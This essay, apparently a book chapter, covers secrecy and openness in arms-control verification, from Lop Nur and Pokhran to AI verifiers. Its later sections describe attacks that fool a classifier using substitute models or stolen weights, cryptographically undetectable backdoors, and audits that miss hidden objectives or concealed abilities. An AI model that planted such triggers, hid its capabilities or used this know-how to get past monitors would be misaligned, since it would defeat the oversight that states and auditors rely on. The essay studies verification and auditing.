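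Visits would tell Washington more about present and future activity at Lop Nur than about what happened there on one day in 2020. China would choose what to show, and visitors shown five harmless tunnels could still wonder about a sixth. If they had a 40 per cent chance of recognising the remains of a test, a clean visit should lower a 50 per cent suspicion of a test to about 38 per cent. China has little reason to accept visits unless Washington says beforehand what it would do in return for a drop of that size.

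## Who gains when a verifier's methods become known

The United States has not published everything it may know about the Lop Nur event. Governments usually defend this kind of secrecy by arguing that an evader who learns how a verifier works can find a way around it. Many cryptographers publish their methods even though they also face determined opponents.

### What plays the part of the key

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* traces the cryptographers' practice to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs advised assuming that the enemy knows the whole cipher system except the *key*, a setting that the users can change. In a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the key is that number. Modern ciphers have so many possible keys that nobody can try them all.

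An army that loses its cipher key can choose another. But if its security depends on keeping the cipher machine's design secret, the capture of one machine can ruin that security, and a replacement may take years to design.

In arms control, the inspectors' choice of time and place is the closest equivalent to a cryptographic key. Suppose a state could cheat at any of 100 sites, and inspectors can visit 30 of them a year. They can publish their instruments, procedures and staff numbers, as long as they draw the 30 sites by lot and keep the list secret until they arrive. If the list leaks, they can draw again. Iraq already knew that inspectors liked to come unannounced, and it bugged their hotel rooms to learn where and when they would go. If an AI verifier's model weights were stolen, its builders would have to retrain it, which is harder than drawing a new list.

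The secret draw protects much less than a cipher key does. Someone who guesses a modern key at random has practically no chance of getting it right, but a state that cheats at one site goes undetected if that site isn't on the list, which happens 70 per cent of the time. The draw is therefore useful mostly when a 30 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the state.

The draw also has to be truly random. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) describes how the Germans weakened their Enigma cipher machine by trying to avoid settings that looked easy to guess. They forbade any letter to stand for its neighbour in the alphabet at one stage of encryption, and once the Allies discovered the rule, they had far fewer combinations to test. Inspectors would make the same mistake if they avoided visiting a site two years running, because the state could then cheat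 safely at any site they had just visited.

Some verifiers have no key, such as a seismic station that stays in one place with roughly the same sensitivity from day to day. By Kerckhoffs's standard, such a verifier is good enough only if its worst-case detection rate is acceptable against an evader who knows everything about it. Where a verifier does have a key, the key doesn't help against a route that inspectors miss under every setting of the key, like the purchases abroad in the inspectorate example.

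### When openness helps both sides equally

Software companies and their critics have long argued about whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer. Defenders can read the code and repair the flaws, but attackers can read it too. Anderson proved in 2002 that, under standard assumptions about how testing removes flaws, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The argument starts from how testers find flaws. They soon come across one that causes a failure every ten minutes, whereas one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours typically takes them about 10,000 hours to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the remaining failure rate of a large program is roughly

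*K*/*t*,

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. With *K* equal to 1, a program that testers have worked on for 10,000 hours fails about once in 10,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find a flaw.

Now suppose the company hides the source code, and every flaw becomes five times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five times for mature systems.) If only the attacker lacked the code, the attacker would need 50,000 hours to find a flaw. But outsiders who also lack the code do most of the testing of a big commercial product, so in 10,000 hours they remove only as many flaws as they would in 2,000 hours with the code. An attacker who had the code could find one of the remaining flaws in 2,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as for the open program.

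Anderson accepts that openness can matter. The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody repairs each one immediately. He compares it to a result in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and that result helps economists see why.

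### How a treaty verifier breaks the symmetry

When methods are public, slow repair of flaws helps the attacker. According to one study Anderson cites, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. A treaty verifier may take even longer, because a repair could require a new seismic station on foreign soil or a new right of access, and the state that wants to cheat may have to agree to it. Some weaknesses can't be repaired, such as the muffling of an explosion by a cavity, although nearer stations reduce the benefit to the cheater.

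An attacker also needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours of searching to find. An attacker who can use any of them finds one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is about one in 1,000. This favors the attacker when a verifier has a huge number of small weaknesses, as image classifiers seem to have. If an inspectorate has only three important weaknesses, a thorough search may well find them all.

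Secrecy is dangerous too, because it can make a weak system look strong. For some 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose designs few outsiders studied. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more followed quickly, and according to Anderson, the attacks made the technology largely ineffective. The processors had a good record for most of those 20 years mainly because hardly anybody had tried to break them.

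The choice of testers matters too. Anderson says that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the hostile people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s, German students who could not legally buy the channel showing *Star Trek* worked hard to break its encryption. A rival state would be at least as motivated, but it might well keep a flaw to itself. Anderson notes that the US government likes to hear of flaws in some products first, so that its agencies can exploit them for a while.

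### Pits and cameras

Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the White House, wanted to reconcile the cryptographers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." His explanation is based on how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

Swire thought the security argument for openness was much weaker for surveillance than for firewalls, because attackers are less likely to discover surveillance on their own. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but the second sees the hole and walks round it. Similarly, hackers can attack a popular firewall thousands of times and tell each other what worked, so its hidden traps soon stop being hidden. But an intruder can walk past a hidden camera every night and never learn that it is there.

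Most verifiers reveal little about their methods to a state that cheats. If the state hears nothing, it can't tell whether the verifier missed the violation or noticed it and decided to wait. Treaty violations are also rare, so most evaders have little experience to learn from. But a verifier that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it. British intelligence faced this problem in the First World War after it decrypted a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. It wanted to show the Americans the telegram without revealing to them that it could read German codes, so it made the leak appear to come from Mexico.

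*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The table uses Swire's names for the categories, and the examples apply them to arms control.

| | Helps evaders little | Helps evaders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | *Open source*: the method for estimating an explosion's yield | *Information sharing*: a flaw in a seal that many inspectors use |
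| **Helps defenders little** | *Public domain*: satellite orbits that amateurs can calculate | *Military*: next week's list of inspections |

In Swire's military case, commanders know who the defenders are, can inform them privately and can order them to act. Disclosure is more useful when the defenders are many, scattered and under nobody's command. Treaty parties fit neither case well. A state that relies on a verifier needs to examine it as a defender would, but it may later want to evade the verifier, and the information that reassured it about the verifier's quality may also help it cheat.

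### Announcing what will be checked

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover. His model treats an exam like police checks for speeding. Pupils who find learning very hard may learn nothing if the exam could cover anything, so it is better to tell them what will be on it, because they will at least learn that part.

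Suppose that a visit to any of the 100 sites always uncovers cheating, and that the state again gains 1 at a site if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of a visit is below 20 per cent. If the inspectors visit 30 sites and keep the choice secret, the chance is 30 per cent, so the state complies at all 100. If they announce the 30 sites in advance, it cheats at the other 70.

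If the gain rises to 4, cheating pays whenever the chance of a visit is below 50 per cent. Thirty secret visits then deter nothing, and the state cheats at every site. The visits catch 30 violations and leave 70 undiscovered. Announcing the visits keeps 30 sites clean but catches nobody, and it also leaves 70 violations undiscovered. Announcing is better when catching a violation cannot undo the harm, as when a speeding driver has killed a pedestrian. It loses this advantage when catching a violation can undo the harm, as when inspectors find a secret plant in time to have it dismantled.

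Announcements are also less useful against a state that needs just one secret plant, which it can build at a site that is not on the list. They make more sense when the listed places hold something that other places don't, such as reactors with a country's declared nuclear fuel. The IAEA's routine visits to Tuwaitha were close to an announced check, and Iraq mostly cheated where the inspectors did not look.

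### The photograph shown to India

In late 1995, American satellites detected activity at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site in the Thar Desert. Burr (2013) published declassified messages from the officials watching it, one of which called the situation "clear as mud". The officials puzzled for days over cables at the site that seemed to change shape between pictures, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from different angles.

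Washington acted anyway. In mid-December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph of the site to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. According to Clark (2021), India had demanded to know why the Americans thought a test was coming. The photograph was persuasive, but it also showed India what kind of activity had attracted attention. On 15 December *The New York Times* reported that the United States suspected India was preparing a test, although the State Department had wanted to keep the matter quiet.

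India did not test that winter, but under a new government it tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and the United States had no warning. India had joined neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the test-ban treaty, so it broke no agreement, but it was still hiding from a verifier that it had been able to study.

Officials at the time thought the photograph had helped India hide, though they were careful about how much. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) wrote that the 1995 protest "may have" given India insight into American methods. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said at a news conference that the Indians had avoided signs "they may have learned were of value to us" (transcript released by the CIA, 1998). Asked whether the ambassador's evidence had given India an edge, he said the United States "probably did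 suffer a little bit", partly from what the ambassador had shown and partly from press reports.

Jeremiah's "little bit" deserves some weight, because it would have suited the intelligence agencies to blame the diplomats. Other evidence also suggests that the photograph was only part of the cause:

- Satellite orbits were no secret. A calculation of the passes over Pokhran in May 1998, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), showed long gaps, and its author had noticed such gaps since at least September 1996. An Indian specialist told The Week (2018) that one can compute when a satellite will pass, and that the main thing was to keep activity at the site to a minimum.
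- The United States had also failed to foresee India's first test, in 1974. Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, found the official explanations of the two failures strikingly similar, and nobody could blame the first on a photograph from 1995.
- The agencies did not make full use of the pictures they had. Burr writes that satellite imagery could have given early warning but nobody analysed it in time. Only one analyst had the regular task of watching the site. When Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the old material for about five days, they could piece together hints that something might be going on.

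Hindsight made that last job easier, as Jeremiah acknowledged. The ten analysts knew when the test had happened and what they were looking for.

Expectations also mattered. The new governing party had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, but American officials assumed that it would drop the promise once in office, as Western parties often do. Indian leaders encouraged this assumption by saying that they were first conducting a long review of security policy. In *India able to evade satellites*, Diamond (1998) reported for the Associated Press that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert when the first clear signs appeared, because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. The analysts had let those pictures reassure them, although India had had more than two years to learn how to keep signs of its activity out of them.

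When asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal". India's half includes all of its secrecy, such as its decision to tell very few people, so the photograph accounts for only part of that half.

### Was the disclosure a mistake?

Jeremiah thought disclosure had probably also averted a test in 1995 or 1996. If he was right, the United States traded some of its ability to detect a later test for a delay of more than two years. He defended the trade by arguing that intelligence is valuable only if somebody uses it.

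The benefit is uncertain too. Burr's documents show American officials doubting whether the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, had decided to test. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without allowing them to go ahead. If Rao was doing that, India may not have tested even without the photograph.

The loss may also have been small. Jeremiah doubted that even perfect warning would have stopped the new government in 1998. *Lessons from India's Nuclear Tests* describes a motive for testing that had little to do with satellites. India's weapons scientists expected tests to do the country more diplomatic and economic harm as international rules tightened, and a government that expects this has more reason to test soon.

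The United States had 29 months to repair the damage before India's tests in May 1998. Once a state has seen which signs give it away, the verifier has to find others, as Jeremiah recommended after the tests. The United States watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Congress had passed a law in October 1996 to give the CIA's director more control over what the various agencies collected, but disputes and vacancies delayed its implementation. According to Best, the Senate did not confirm the first deputy responsible for coordinating the agencies until May 1998. The director accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations on 2 June. Anderson's theorem assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it, but most of the repair had not been carried out when India tested.

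If Washington had stated its conclusion without showing the photograph, India could have denied everything more easily, and other governments would have had only Washington's word for it.

### When hiding is harder or beside the point

India could change how a desert looked from above, but other kinds of evidence are harder to manipulate. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea contradicted the state's declared history of plutonium production. A government that learns how laboratories analyze such samples cannot change how it already made its plutonium. It can clean equipment, withhold material or keep inspectors out, but any of these may look suspicious. Revealing this method therefore harms the verifier less than revealing what photo-interpreters look for.

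The contradiction may mean that North Korea underrated the laboratories, since a government that expected them to catch a false declaration would presumably have written a better one. But it may equally have understood the risk and thought it could live with exposure. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied North Korea's nuclear violations from 1992 to 2009 alongside three other cases. They found that its leader, Kim Jong Il, believed his regime was at stake and sought temporary compromises only under military threat. That fits a government willing to risk exposure, but it is weak evidence about 1992 because it covers many years and agreements and does not show what officials then knew about sample analysis.

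The motive is clearer in the case of the radar the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk, in breach of its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. When the two countries signed the treaty, such a violation seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. The Soviets built the radar anyway, and Koch and colleagues conclude that they expected an American response they could accept. Washington demanded for more than six years that the Soviets dismantle the radar, and eventually got its way.

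To build the radar at Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union only had to underestimate how persistently the United States would object. Detection was never in doubt, so more secrecy about American satellites would hardly have helped. In the terms of the inspection model, the Soviet Union underestimated *c*, the penalty for getting caught.

### An open network and secret satellites

The IMS is about as open as a verifier can be. States know where its stations are and can examine its recordings, and scientists have published estimates of the smallest explosion it can detect in different regions. National intelligence systems are mostly secret. Other governments know that the satellites exist, but not exactly how sharp their pictures are, where the spies are or whose phones are being tapped.

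When a verifier's methods are known, a state can check a verifier it did not build. Once they could see the evidence, an outside seismologist noticed the extra signal in the Lop Nur recording, and the IAEA exposed the Niger forgeries.

Open evidence can also help check the claims of a state that exaggerates. India said its tests on 11 May 1998 had a total yield of slightly over 55 kilotons, while some Western scientists estimated 10 to 15. Seismic stations abroad did not detect the two further tests India said it conducted on 13 May. An intelligence agency might have reached the same conclusions in secret, but other governments would have had to take them on trust.

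The drawback of openness is that it lets an evader plan. A state that knows the network's threshold can choose a yield below it, with a margin for error. It can also rehearse by setting off legal chemical explosions of different sizes and checking which ones appear in the network's published lists. In Swire's account, hidden defences become less effective when attackers can easily make repeated attempts, and these explosions give the state that opportunity.

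Secrecy reduces that confidence. A source that a state suspects can deter it, whether or not the source exists, as with the evader who was unsure how well inspectors watched purchases abroad. A source the evader does not suspect cannot deter it, although it may still catch the violation. So a government that wants to deter violations should let others know that it has sources beyond the open network but keep the details secret. Swire's 2004 article lists deterrence among the reasons disclosure may not help attackers.

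Secrecy is also easy to overuse. Swire argues that government agencies have strong incentives to hide more than is good for society, because they face no competitors. An agency that refuses to show its evidence may be protecting a source or covering up weak analysis, and outsiders cannot tell which. UNSCOM had better reason to hide part of its knowledge from Iraq, because it was using that knowledge to test Iraqi declarations.

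The two designs can work together. In the Iraqi truck chase of 1991, inspectors used secret satellite images to decide where to go, and their own photographs gave the Security Council evidence it could accept without trusting American intelligence. Iraq could infer from the inspectors' arrival that somebody had been watching the trucks, but it learned less than it would have from seeing the satellite images.

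The owner of a secret system can fix a weakness overnight without asking anyone, but only if the owner knows about it. An open network gives outside scientists a chance to find the weakness first, but the member states may then argue for years about who will pay for a new station and where to put it.

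## Sharing the internals of an AI verifier

A state that wants to hide an explosion from the IMS can look up where the stations are, but it can test a full-scale disguise only by setting off a bomb, which seismologists may notice. An AI verifier is a trained model stored as a file, so a state that has a copy can test thousands of disguised violations on its own computers and keep one that passes, without anyone else learning about the ones that failed.

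A planner of decoupled tests has to rely on forecasts like those that failed at Azgir. An evader with the verifier's weights can run the verifier on a given recording instead of estimating the result. The weights do not help the evader produce that recording, which still requires real rock or real buildings.

If one of two rival states builds the verifier, keeping the weights secret stops only the other state from using them to rehearse violations. The state that built the verifier has the weights from the start, and the treaty usually binds that state too.

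### Four levels of access

The table shows what an evader and an honest inspecting state can do with different amounts of access, though the same government may be both.

| Access | What an evader can learn | What an inspecting state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy only | The average, and perhaps which data to train a similar model on | Almost nothing, unless it trusts whoever ran the tests |
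| A limited number of queries | Whether a few chosen disguises pass | A few of its own cases, including staged violations |
| Unlimited queries | Which disguises pass, and how the verdict shifts as it varies them | Faults that affect many ordinary cases |
| Weights and training data | All of this in private, and which alterations would change the verdict | How the model works inside, what it learned from, and how it responds to further training |

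An evader that knows only the published accuracy can still train a *substitute model*, its own classifier for the same task. It can then build a disguise that fools the substitute. That disguise will often fool the verifier too, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

If the verifier runs on the builder's computers, the builder can count and log a state's queries, so a long rehearsal leaves a record. A state with its own copy of the weights can rehearse without creating that record.

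### Attack success by level of access

Computer scientists have measured how much access helps an attacker, mostly with image classifiers. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on two versions of the same classifier, one trained normally and one trained on altered pictures to resist attacks. The attackers worked on 5,000 photographs and could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

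Against the hardened version, attacks built on an ordinary substitute model succeeded on 1 to 3 per cent of the photographs. The best attack that used only queries succeeded on 16 per cent, and a strong attack with full access succeeded on 44 per cent. Against the ordinary version, the best substitute attack succeeded on 90 per cent. Keeping the internals secret therefore protected the hardened classifier well, but it could have lowered the success rate against the ordinary one by at most ten percentage points.

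An attacker can succeed more often by choosing a substitute that resembles the target. When Djilani and colleagues switched to hardened substitutes, one attack's success rate against a leading hardened classifier rose from 0.5 to 8 per cent. Against an ordinary classifier, hardened substitutes gave a lower success rate than ordinary ones, by 35 percentage points on average.

Even a vague description of the verifier can be useful to an evader. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, confirmed this with nine attacks on 181 classifiers. On one set of small pictures, one of the better attacks raised the error rate of hardened classifiers by 3 percentage points when the attacker's substitute model was ordinary, and by 17 points when it was also hardened. To choose the better substitute, the attacker needed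 to know only whether the target was hardened.

In tests on other kinds of image model, attacks also succeeded less often against models the attacker lacked access to. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, a 2025 paper on face recognition, attacks with full access to a model usually had success rates above 90 per cent, but they succeeded less often when the researchers used them against other models. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that standard attacks developed on substitute models were much less successful against a faked-image detector that the attacker had not seen.

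None of these experiments involved a treaty verifier, so applying their results to one is an inference. Most of the substitutes were trained on the same public pictures as their targets. A state that could not get the verifier's training data would probably build a poorer substitute, which is a reason to protect the data as well as the weights. But a state disguising a factory may change pixel values by far more than 4 steps in 255.

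### Knowing which disguise will work

These success rates understate the value of a copy, because an evader can use it to choose where and how to cheat. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that attacks developed on a substitute model are not guaranteed to succeed. An attacker with the real model can test each attack before using it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the figures for the hardened classifier applied to a verifier that examines satellite pictures. A state has ten possible sites for a secret plant and designs a disguise for each. If the state has a copy of the verifier, each disguise has a 44 per cent chance of working. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one disguise works, and the state can use its copy to find out which. It then builds at that site and faces almost no risk from this verifier.

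If the state has only a substitute, each disguise has about a 3 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one of the ten would work is 26 per cent, but the state cannot tell which, so it faces a 97 per cent chance of detection wherever it builds. In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, a 20 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter it.

The gap would be smaller in practice because real disguises have to work despite changes in light and viewing angle, and an analyst may look at the same pictures. The ten outcomes would also not be independent if the disguises were variations on one idea. But the calculation shows why an attack that fails more often than it succeeds can still be good enough for a state that can test its disguises beforehand.

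### The case for looking inside

The state that relies on the verifier worries instead that the builder may have planted a *hidden trigger*, also called a backdoor, which is a feature of the input that makes the model give the answer the builder wants. A verifier might judge every ordinary site correctly but clear any site whose roofs carry a certain faint pattern. Its track record would be excellent because no past site had the pattern.

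Black-box testing is bad at finding hidden triggers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A builder who wants to hide a trigger can make it far rarer than one in a billion.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formalized this worry mathematically in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells customers a service that tells them how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

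The first construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The tampered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature in its fine details. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester who can only query the model can find even one input on which the two differ, and someone who has seen such inputs cannot make new ones.

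That construction works for any model, but it does not protect the builder against an inspector who can read the network. The second kind does, for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. The builder trains on the agreed data with the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even given the weights and the data, no efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, again under cryptographic assumptions.

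Two years later, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors of AI systems generally need access to their internals. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, auditors can search for failures much more efficiently, examine what the model represents internally, and train it a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Training data and development records help them decide where to search.

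*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing should be the minimum in any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. Inspecting weights lacks this advantage, because a state that has examined them still needs to know that the verifier is running the same weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the examination and the deployed model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and can help show which model it is running. They warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

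### What later tests and proofs have found

Queries can find more than the proofs might suggest, as long as the fault is broad. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times. It had access only to their predictions, and nobody had told it about the flaws.

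GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two unflawed networks, and it described them hardly any better than it had from queries alone. But the groups with underestimated risks made up 6 to 13 per cent of patients, so 100 ordinary cases would probably have included several of these patients, while a secret trigger would not appear in any of the cases.

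The AI auditor also reported many problems, of which a program could check 1,089. Sixty per cent of those reports failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Between rival states, each such report could become an accusation that the builder had sabotaged the verifier.

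The largest recent effort to find hidden triggers was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspectors have other models to compare with, but the oddities become fainter in large, complex models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It needs much more computing but was arguably the more successful in the programme's competitions.

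A method that worked on images often failed on language. Reese and colleagues also found that models pick up exploitable weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. This is a problem for a treaty, because an inspector who finds a weakness may be unable to tell whether anyone planted it. The researchers consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models and too expensive to run on them.

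Experiments on language models support giving inspectors more than query access. *AuditBench* (2026) describes two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were concealing their abilities. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that queries rarely exposed a planted loyalty even when the auditors knew whom it favoured, but a check of the training data identified the planted examples. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends testing both behaviour and weights at every stage of training.

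*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) put the signature method from the proofs into working image classifiers and found that its main drawback was the amount of computation it needs. An inspector with full access might notice the extra computation.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the stronger result, in which the inspector sees all the weights, to standard types of image classifier. On one common set of small pictures, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time. Three existing detection programs did only slightly better than chance, roughly equivalent to 56 per cent accuracy.

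The proof compares the tampered model with a clean one that has random noise in its weights, and relies on the claim that no sound detector could flag the clean one. A suspicious state could reject any verifier with unexplained noise, even a clean one. It could also ask why a verifier is 1.5 to 8.5 points less accurate than a comparable model, since tampering lowered accuracy by that much in the experiments.

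Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed a stronger result for a narrower class of deep networks. Their trigger lets the builder change an input greatly while barely changing the model's output, so the model might give a violation nearly the same output as an innocent case. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, no test of the weights, however much computing power the inspector has, can beat guessing by more than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring some slowly growing factors. For a million numbers compressed into 100, that is around 1 per cent.

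The result requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. A state could refuse a verifier of that design. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in one of the 2022 constructions. An outsider without the secret key could find changes at least as powerful as the builder's, so the trigger gave the builder no advantage.

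These proofs show that a clean inspection of the weights cannot rule out a trigger in a treaty verifier. Full access lets an inspector find careless tampering and many honest mistakes, but a rival with good cryptographers may avoid both. The proofs do not show that a trigger would go unnoticed, because its builder would still have to make it work on real sensor data, keep the key secret for years, and rely on everyone who helped to stay silent.

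### Examination in a secure facility

States could try to let inspectors examine the weights without letting them take a copy. Casper and colleagues propose having auditors work at the developer's site, and cite the IAEA, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Alternatively, auditors could run tests remotely through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, and the developer then runs the tests on the real one. The interface needs careful design because certain intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

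This keeps an evader from practicing against the verifier at length in private, while leaving an honest inspector most of its tools. But however large the model's weights are, an inspector can easily remember a finding such as "this verifier overlooks buildings under a certain kind of roof." Casper and colleagues would rely on contracts and legal penalties to keep auditors quiet, which is reasonable for an auditing firm but does little when the auditor's own government wants the information.

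The two states could restrict what leaves the room to a list of results that both have approved. This protects the verifier better, but the inspecting state then has to trust that the machine in the room ran its tests properly. Baker and colleagues say that somebody still has to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

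### Limits on queries

A limit on queries works only if it is very tight. In the satellite picture example, each disguise from a substitute model had a 3 per cent chance of working. A state that is allowed to test ten disguises on the real verifier has a 26 per cent chance of finding one that passes. With 100 queries, its chance is 95 per cent. The state can do this without any insight into the model, as long as it learns whether each disguise passed.

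A query limit strict enough to hinder an evader also keeps an honest inspector from learning much about the verifier's accuracy. Even if the inspector used all ten queries on staged violations and the verifier caught every one, its miss rate for that kind of violation could plausibly be as high as 25 per cent.

To hide the verdicts on particular cases, the operator could return only the total score for a large batch. A state could still work out the verdict on one disguised violation by filling the rest of the batch with cases whose verdicts it already knows. Rounding the totals would make this harder. An independent tester who chooses the cases and keeps them secret would be better still, if both states can agree on a tester.

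### A late random choice among models

A lottery could decide at the last moment which of several verifiers judges a case. Carlini and colleagues say that information a defender keeps secret must be easy to replace, and that an attacker must not be able to work it out from queries. A fresh random draw meets both conditions. Retraining is slow and queries reveal something about the model, so a fixed set of weights does not meet them.

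The benefit may be small, though. Fenaux and colleagues worked out the best strategies for a defender who can secretly choose between a hardened classifier and an ordinary one. On a large set of photographs, the best strategy was to use the ordinary one about 12 per cent of the time, which lowered the attacker's success by only 0.18 points compared with announcing a fixed choice. On a set of small pictures, it made no difference. They suspect that a mixture of more varied defences would help more, but they did not test one.

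A different lottery would help against triggers. Suppose the builder trains ten verifiers in the same way, the other state picks nine at random to take apart, and the tenth is used unopened. If the builder tampers with only one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is the one used. If the builder tampers with all ten, and the inspectors have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing the tampering in each one they open, they have a 96 per cent chance of noticing it at least once.

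The scheme has two serious flaws. If the builder uses a trigger that no inspector can detect, opening nine models for inspection is no better than opening one. The nine opened models would also closely resemble the tenth, so an evader could rehearse effectively on them. The image experiments suggest that a disguise that fools all nine would have a good chance of fooling the tenth.

### Retraining after inspection

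The builder could train the verifier further after the inspectors leave, so that any copy they took or weakness they remember is out of date. But a little retraining leaves the model similar to the old one, so attacks developed against the old model can still work. The inspectors also approved only the old model, and the builder could plant a trigger during the retraining.

Retraining does not reliably remove a trigger either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based trigger can survive it. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their trigger only in some cases, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

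Training a new verifier from scratch is more promising. In the second kind of construction from 2022, as in the one Bogdanov and colleagues describe, the builder tampers only with random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the other party supply those numbers, or that several servers generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. The builder would also have to prove that it carried out the agreed training, and producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this approach suits a builder who supplies only computing power. If the builder also supplies the expertise, it is harder for the other party to know what an honest training procedure would be.

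If two rival states both know the training data, the program and the random numbers, each can repeat the training and get the verifier or something very close to it. Sharing the random numbers therefore removes one way of planting a trigger, but it also gives each government a model on which to test planned violations. To avoid that, the random numbers would have to stay inside a machine that neither side can open alone.

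### Adding sensors that no copy can imitate

A state cannot learn from a copy of the verifier what the sensors will record, so sensors whose readings are hard to predict offer some protection even if the whole model is public.

A second check outside the model helps more. Suppose a state has rehearsed until the AI verifier has only a 2 per cent chance of catching its violation, and an unrelated sensor has a 30 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the combined chance is 31 per cent, nearly all of it from the sensor. That is enough to deter the state if it would gain 1 from the violation and lose 4 if caught. However, if the same AI model judges the sensor's readings, the state can include them in its rehearsals, and the second check may add very little.

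Baker and colleagues propose power meters for data centres to help inspectors under an AI agreement check whether the declared computing accounts for all the activity. A state might learn to write a false activity log that an AI auditor accepts, but a large hidden training run would still use electricity. The inspectors would need to know how much power the declared work should draw and to prevent tampering with the meters. Baker and colleagues list both as open research problems.
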